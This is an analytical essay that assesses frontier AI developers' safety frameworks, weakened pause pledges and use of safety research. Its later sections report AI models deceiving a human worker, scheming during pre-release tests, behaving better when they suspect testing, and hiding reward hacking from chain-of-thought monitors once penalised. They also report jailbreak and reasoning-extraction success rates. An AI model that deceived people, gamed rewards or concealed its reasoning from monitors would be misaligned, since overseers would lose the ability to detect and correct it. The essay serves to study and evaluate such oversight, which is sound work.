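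The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers. The companies with the most capable models may take the commitments most seriously, but they also have the most staff to write reports, which could explain their higher scores.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Companies write their safety frameworks themselves, unlike the White House commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

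In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored 12 companies' safety frameworks. It used 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, using only commitments that some AI company has already put in writing. So although low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, companies could do much better by copying each other. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who takes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company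 scored 20%. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors, so not knowing how is a poor excuse for these gaps.

Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could skip these steps without clearly breaking a promise. Most leave it unclear who has the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

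The study graded documents, so to judge conduct we have to look at individual cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when companies change or breach their safety policies.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. Outsiders can easily check whether a model meets a numerical limit, but developers can also easily aim for a score just inside it.

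In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and the company acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure that ability, so under its own reading it couldn't reliably tell which models needed the safeguards. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

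Google released a much stronger version of its "Deep Think" mode in the same month and at first cited safety tests of the older model. It later said it had done additional tests before the launch. Gallagher suspects that users had a new, unannounced model for a week, but this is an inference from the timing of Google's next release.

The Midas Project looks for violations, so we can't use its list to tell how often companies keep their word. Still, all three companies released the model and then defended their reading of the rule, when a cautious reading would have meant a delay. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits several smaller lapses from the first year, including a round of safety tests that finished three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

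### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators, using public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades.

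| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts could weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so we can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of A and F.

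Mistral, the French company that came last, objected to the method. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers choose the safety controls. It added that a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. The complaint about downloadable models is reasonable for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of a model. But a company that publishes its model's weights can also publish a safety framework, and the reviewers marked Mistral down for having none.

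The institute is also not neutral. As Axios noted, it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can oppose that policy and still keep every promise it has made. Harsh reviewers would lower every company's grade, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades themselves.

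Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there was little interest in the survey at first, but that more than half of the companies took part in the latest one, and "it shows that they care." They may well care about their grade, but answering 35 questions takes some staff time and doesn't delay any model, so a company indifferent to catastrophe could easily do it for the publicity.

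The reviewers' most serious accusation was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The accusation against Anthropic is the easiest to check, because the company publishes its old policies.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet its safety requirements for them. It would test a model every time the model's effective compute (a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test showed signs of a dangerous ability and the safeguards for it were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

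Anthropic stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and its board could revise the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and described the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

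Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place. But a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

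Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, it will delay until it matches their precautions.

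Anthropic no longer promises to stop in the situation between these two cases, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. It also expects the most danger in that situation. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

Some readers complained, and Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its promises did not require it.

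| Version | When Anthropic promises to stop or delay | Effect of a careless competitor |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | None, short of an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Whenever the required security is not ready | Anthropic may lower its requirements |
| February 2026 | If it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | In a close race, no promise to stop |
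| July 2026 | As in February | As in February, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The rewrite also now requires Anthropic to publish a list of safety goals by which the public can judge it and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic has set out rules for outside experts to review the reports. These measures take staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't stop a training run.

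Anthropic's 2025 policy required that a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress be protected, at a minimum, against theft by state-level attackers. In 2026, Anthropic moved that standard to its recommendations for the industry and planned instead to complete ambitious research projects on security. Promising research may be the honest choice if nobody yet knows how to meet the standard, but Anthropic can complete the projects without making its models secure against a state.

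### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI introduced its first framework in December 2023, calling it "a living document" (OpenAI, 2023). It said then that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI replaced this rule in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a model with "High" capability now needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's management decides. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though the company insisted it would do so cautiously.

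OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Outside experts were divided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company, but complained that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

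The claim that Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their safety promises rests on the judgement of the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers. They urged Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on pause commitments, and found it unclear which body in the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement. They listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their pledges, but credited it with a more detailed framework than before. Given the institute's leanings, this is weaker evidence than a change we can see by comparing versions of Anthropic's policy.

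### Why did the pledges weaken?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient." According to Gallagher, they argue that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not accept promises that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts with safety as its aim would therefore have to behave much like one that maximises profit.

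Anthropic's pledge lasted about 19 months after that prediction. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the new one in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fits the 2025 footnote well, but the 2023 policy less well. The 2023 emergency exception was for something like a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic had expressly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse.

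Karnofsky also argued, more convincingly, that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous ability could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure. But a promise that would do a company too much harm to keep can corrupt the tests that are supposed to trigger it, and a company may report a danger more honestly if it doesn't then have to stop. On the other hand, a company willing to accept the losses from a pause would have felt much less of this pressure. His account suggests that keeping the pledge had come to mean greater losses than Anthropic would accept.

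Some revisions plausibly reflect better knowledge of the risks. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In 2024 it dropped one trigger for stricter safeguards, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, because it no longer believed that the early stages of this ability called for them. It also added triggers, including one for AI that speeds up AI research, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted fewer obligations. But Anthropic justified ending the unconditional pause by arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It did not argue that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

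The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose four developers each have a model that might escape control, and the risks are small, equal and independent. If one developer stops, about a quarter of the risk disappears, which is a worthwhile reduction, so the argument is weak. If the danger comes mainly from whichever company first builds a much more powerful system, the argument is strong, because a pause by a company in second place changes very little.

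Anthropic had already considered careless rivals in 2023 and promised to pause anyway, perhaps hoping that others would copy it. Many did publish frameworks, but usually with enough discretion to avoid a firm pledge. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were approaching its thresholds. Two weeks before it rewrote the promise in 2026, it reported that its newest model could not yet do the whole job of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had the risks from misaligned models under control, but would not by itself have forced a pause. The next threshold required security against state attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen when it changed the promise.

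None of this shows that Anthropic's motivation fell. Suppose a company would pause for up to three months to avoid a catastrophe. In 2023 it expects its pledge to require a two-month pause, so it makes the pledge sincerely. By 2026 it expects a year-long pause and withdraws the pledge, though it would still accept three months. A company whose leaders had stopped caring would withdraw it too. The two companies would act differently only if they expected a moderate pause, such as two months, which the first would accept and the second would not.

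Competition explains why Anthropic's new promises depend on what its rivals do. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors are careful enough, and a company that only wanted to avoid constraints would choose conditions like these. The change is good evidence that Anthropic would not accept a long pause while its rivals continued, but it is not much evidence about whether Anthropic would make smaller sacrifices for safety.

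### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A few months later, OpenAI faced a moderate sacrifice to keep its safety promises. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

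OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When the paper was published, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet new security rules. Automated monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

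On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It also restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking tools. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned customers that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

This is the best public evidence that a frontier developer will give up something substantial when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development at this level, and the company slowed down to put them in place without waiting for its rivals to agree. To prevent this kind of accident, it was therefore willing to give up at least two weeks of an important stage of training and to accept continuing delays and monitoring.

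However, OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to act. The break-in was public and had harmed another company, and a model that can hack from inside OpenAI's research computers threatens OpenAI first. OpenAI's response is weaker evidence of what it would give up to prevent a harm that fell mainly on strangers and was not yet public. Two weeks is also much shorter than the pause Anthropic was unwilling to promise.

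OpenAI also began to rewrite its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was doing so now that models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly set in 2023. OpenAI said it needed an approach broader than the existing rules, and the August measures support this. But a company that revises its rules just as they begin to constrain it has a chance to loosen them, so the wording of the new framework matters more than usual.

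### The 2026 calls to slow down

By mid-2026 the leaders of several frontier developers were calling for restraint. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause. Each call was conditional on several well-resourced companies in the United States, China and elsewhere stopping together, on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none defined what would start or end a pause.

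A company gives up little by making a conditional promise if the conditions are unlikely to be met. If a chief executive offers to pause for six months provided everyone else does too, but thinks there is a 5% chance that they will agree, the expected pause is about nine days. Even that overstates the sacrifice, because a company that pauses along with all its rivals doesn't fall behind them.

The proposals became more specific in the autumn. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that he wanted companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether a company followed its own safety commitments. That month OpenAI backed a bill that would require such evaluators, and Elon Musk proposed that developers test one another's models.

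Evaluators take up some of a company's staff time and somewhat reduce its secrecy, but they don't slow its research unless a bad finding has consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own, and that companies must also have a duty to fix what the testers find. But the proposal to let evaluators in doesn't need China's agreement, and any developer could adopt it without waiting for the others.

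Amodei went further in November, proposing a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would let the government block risky training runs. It would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is four to six times as long as OpenAI's pause in August, and a developer would have to wait again after each large advance. Such a law would hold Anthropic back, but it would also bind its American competitors, so Anthropic would lose ground mainly to developers abroad. Amodei opposed a general pause.

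On 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI could be giving up a great deal or nothing, depending on where the limits are set, and the proposal depends on an agreement that does not yet exist. Brockman had also helped to fund Leading the Future's campaign against regulation, so either he has changed his mind about binding limits or he prefers ones that the companies negotiate themselves.

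A limit on AI capabilities could constrain some companies more than others, depending on the measure it uses. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He may be right, but both men work for companies that such a limit would bind, and a company could gain an advantage from a measure that constrains its competitors' methods more than its own.

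Anthropic could follow Amodei's 60-day wait on its own, before any law requires it. It would lose some of its lead by doing so, and that would be much stronger evidence of motivation than either of his essays.

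## Which safety research have AI companies put to use?

Developers have used some safety research without any law requiring it, and in a few cases we can follow the work from publication to practice. We can often estimate what the company gave up. It is harder to tell whether it would have done the same without the research, because the evidence can only be indirect. If a company had a commercial reason to adopt a practice, or had adopted it before the research came out, the research probably made less difference.

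### Learning from human feedback

People often can't write down exactly what they want an AI system to do, although they recognise it when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a way round this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One of them was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their method, a person compares two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score *r* so that

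probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)))

If two options score equally, people should prefer each half the time, and if one scores a point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The system then trains to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. For the largest model, the feedback stage used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, the model it started from. The trained models did slightly worse on some standard tests, but the researchers removed most of this loss, which they called an "alignment tax", by mixing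 in some of the original training data. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and other developers adopted similar methods.

Adopting a method this cheap and useful is almost no evidence that a company cares about safety. Christiano himself doubted that the research had changed much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that imitating good human answers worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that as models improved, someone was increasingly certain to use human feedback anyway. Some other safety researchers thought he underestimated how much ChatGPT's success had sped up the race between companies.

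If he was right, the research mainly led developers to adopt the method sooner. If they would otherwise have adopted it two years later, for example, the alignment researchers deserve credit for two years of better-behaved chatbots, rather than for every year of use since 2022. They also deserve some blame if those chatbots brought more dangerous models two years closer.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

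Tests for dangerous abilities have much less commercial value. Customers may want to know how well a model writes software, but few will pay more for a model because its developer checked whether it could help build a biological weapon.

One of the first outside tests took place before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI, examined whether early versions of the model could acquire resources and copy themselves to other computers. It found them ineffective at this, though in one exercise the model told an online worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out software. The testers did not have the final version. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI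 and Anthropic, called for developers to run such tests throughout training, give outsiders access, and use the results to decide whether to continue. Within a year all three companies had published safety frameworks that relied on such tests.

The main drawback of safety testing for companies is the time it takes before a launch, which they have tried to reduce. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Automation may have accounted for some of the reduction, but testers told the newspaper that the work had become less thorough.

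Outside tests have occasionally influenced a model before its release. Apollo Research, a British non-profit, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. But Anthropic's own staff had found related problems, so the company might have fixed them without Apollo's advice. Apollo's test did create a public record, because Anthropic published the warning.

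Companies have run these tests more reliably than they have published the results. Google promised at an international summit in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, and had made similar promises before. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which developers usually disclose this information. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Fortune found Meta's card for Llama 4 about as thin. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. These companies had apparently accepted the case for testing but treated the report as optional when a launch was due.

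Google now publishes far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. It is hard to say how much of this change is due to research, because by 2026 Google also faced critical press coverage, competitors with long reports and transparency laws.

Developers have also disagreed about which abilities to test for. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its safety framework tracks in April 2025, saying it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and other means. Google, by contrast, set thresholds for harmful manipulation. Both companies had access to the same research on how well AI models persuade people, so their decisions must have depended on more than that research.

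### Classifiers that block weapons requests

In January 2025, Anthropic researchers described a filter that makes the company's product slightly worse for ordinary customers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*). They wrote a list of permitted subjects, such as ordinary chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as the production of chemical weapons. An AI model turned the list into thousands of example conversations, including attempts to disguise a forbidden request. They then trained two classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) on these examples. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway.

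In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. An earlier version had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts by paid attackers but refused too many harmless questions to be usable.

Anthropic switched on classifiers of this type with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. Its safety framework required stronger protection in that case. Anthropic had made this commitment before the research was done, and it funded the research partly so that it could keep the commitment and still release the model.

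This is much better evidence of motivation than the use of human feedback, because customers don't ask for a filter that costs more to run and sometimes interrupts a biology student. But a company whose product helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and perhaps a ban, so even one that cared only about profit might decide the filter was worth having. OpenAI introduced its own monitors for biological requests in the same year, which suggests that the companies were responding to a shared fear as well as to one team's findings. Anthropic also worked to reduce the expense, and by January 2026 its researchers had a new version that added only about 1% to computing costs.

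### Looking inside models before release

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For years companies paid for this work with little prospect of using it in a product. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested it as a way to inspect models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the known biases of the systems that scored it and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

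Anthropic used interpretability in its checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour harder to trust. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Anthropic still released it. The research added to what the company knew and told the public, but there is no sign that it affected the launch.

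In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into meaningful parts, because they hadn't helped enough. A much simpler tool, the linear probe, had done better at detecting harmful requests. A probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, so running one takes very little compute. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported that their work had informed the use of probes against misuse in the public version of Gemini. Google might have built some other filter without this research, but it would probably have been more expensive. The research was therefore useful to Google, even if this case is only weak evidence of how much the company would give up for safety.

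### The recommendation to keep reasoning readable

Many models write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, asked developers to keep this text useful for monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) noted in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models plan to cheat, their reasoning often shows it, in phrases like "Let's hack", and that a second AI system can read the reasoning and flag it. The signatories, who all signed as individuals, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

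They had a technical reason for hoping that the text reveals some of the model's actual reasoning. Most frontier models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a word. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only through the written text. A long enough sequence of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. This doesn't apply to short tasks, where a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already shown that the text can leave out a lot. When researchers slipped hints into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

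Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. The group did not call for a ban on training a model's reasoning directly, and thought a small loss of readability might be worth accepting if such training made a model much safer.

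OpenAI's researchers had given a firmer warning in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. When they penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. They advised developers not to strongly penalise frontier models for what appears in their reasoning.

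OpenAI already had a similar practice. When it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users, citing monitoring and "competitive advantage" among its reasons. It wanted to avoid training that reasoning to comply with its policies. So OpenAI would very probably have protected its models' reasoning without the joint paper. The paper may have mattered more at other companies, and its list of signatories made it harder for them to drop the practice quietly.

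### Google's accident

In October 2026 Google gave the clearest public account of what happens when a developer breaks this rule. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The post uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the post, had also signed the 2025 paper.

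Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on the run, which was small and played no part in any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, the rate at which the model mentioned cheating stayed roughly the same.

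If the 26% rise measures the number of shortcuts, and the model took 100 at the beginning, it would have mentioned 89 and hidden 11. By the end it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and hiding 46. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while an engineer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement. The count of suspicious words fell by far more than the number of mentioned shortcuts in this calculation, perhaps because the model still mentioned many of them but only briefly. Google measured cheating indirectly and did only one run of each kind, but its result agrees with what OpenAI's researchers found in 2025.

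The accident is good evidence that Google had put the research to use, in that it had a rule that matched the research, treated the breach as an error, compared the run with another one and published unflattering numbers. However, the rule required little sacrifice. A penalty that teaches a model to cheat silently makes the model worse as well as less safe, so a company that cared only about its product would also want to avoid such a penalty.

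It also shows how a company can accept a recommendation and still fail to carry it out. A modern training system has many graders, filters and pieces of shared code, and none of them can be allowed to use the model's reasoning. Anthropic disclosed a comparable accident in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and the same error had affected two earlier models. Researchers who want companies to follow this recommendation may therefore achieve more by writing a test that detects such leaks than by persuading another executive to agree with it.

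The Chinese developer DeepSeek has deliberately trained a model's reasoning. It rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, accepting slightly worse performance so that people could read the reasoning more easily. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) suggests rewarding a model for reasoning that helps a monitor predict its behaviour. This improved monitoring in several settings, including with models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The study doesn't establish whether the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade the monitor. If they do, "never train on the reasoning" is too simple a rule, as Korbak's group suspected.

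### When readable reasoning becomes expensive

Developers have followed the group's first two requests reasonably well. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced a test of whether a model can deliberately change its written reasoning, as it would need to do to hide something from a monitor. The models did badly, which is reassuring. The test was soon useful outside OpenAI too. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, which nobody knew when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

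Only the request about training and release decisions could require a developer to give up a lot. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. The Information had reported that week that Astra uses a technique called "recurrent depth". This lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning, according to a TechCrunch story in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). A model like this can run information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it would rely less on the text as working memory. That would weaken the technical argument for monitoring.

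OpenAI disputed the report, telling Mills (2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*) that Astra's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer and that the company had not intended the model to write less. Even by OpenAI's account, though, it released a stronger model that was harder to monitor. This was compatible with the 2025 recommendation, which asked developers only to weigh readability against other things. But it suggests that OpenAI has limited motivation to keep reasoning readable when a large gain in performance is at stake.

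Pachocki expects the problem to grow. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), he and his colleagues describe monitorability as central to the company's arguments that its models are safe. They found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. They conclude that models' reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Their measures are indirect, but the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

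If this is right, ordinary progress threatens readable reasoning just as careless training does, and a company has to either give up some of that progress or find another way to monitor its models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on every frontier developer to publish how the amount of work its models can do without written reasoning changes as they get better at predicting text, which OpenAI has already done. The post also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond monitoring models through their written reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, goes further and argues that companies must not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. Unlike the 2025 recommendation, this rule would have counted against releasing Astra.

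Companies do protect the reasoning very effectively from rivals, who can use it to train cheaper models. OpenAI found that a model learns more from another model's exact reasoning than from a summary. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning worked 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later. OpenAI also defends this protection on safety grounds, because a copied model could have dangerous hacking skills. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an agent goes wrong. Hiding the reasoning is consistent with the 2025 paper, whose signatories declined to recommend showing it to users because a company might then train it to look respectable. But when only the developer can read the reasoning, outsiders can't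 check whether it is still informative.

### What companies passed over

The proposals that companies have ignored or dropped usually asked them for something scarce, such as the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues wanted spent on safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and none of the leading companies paused.

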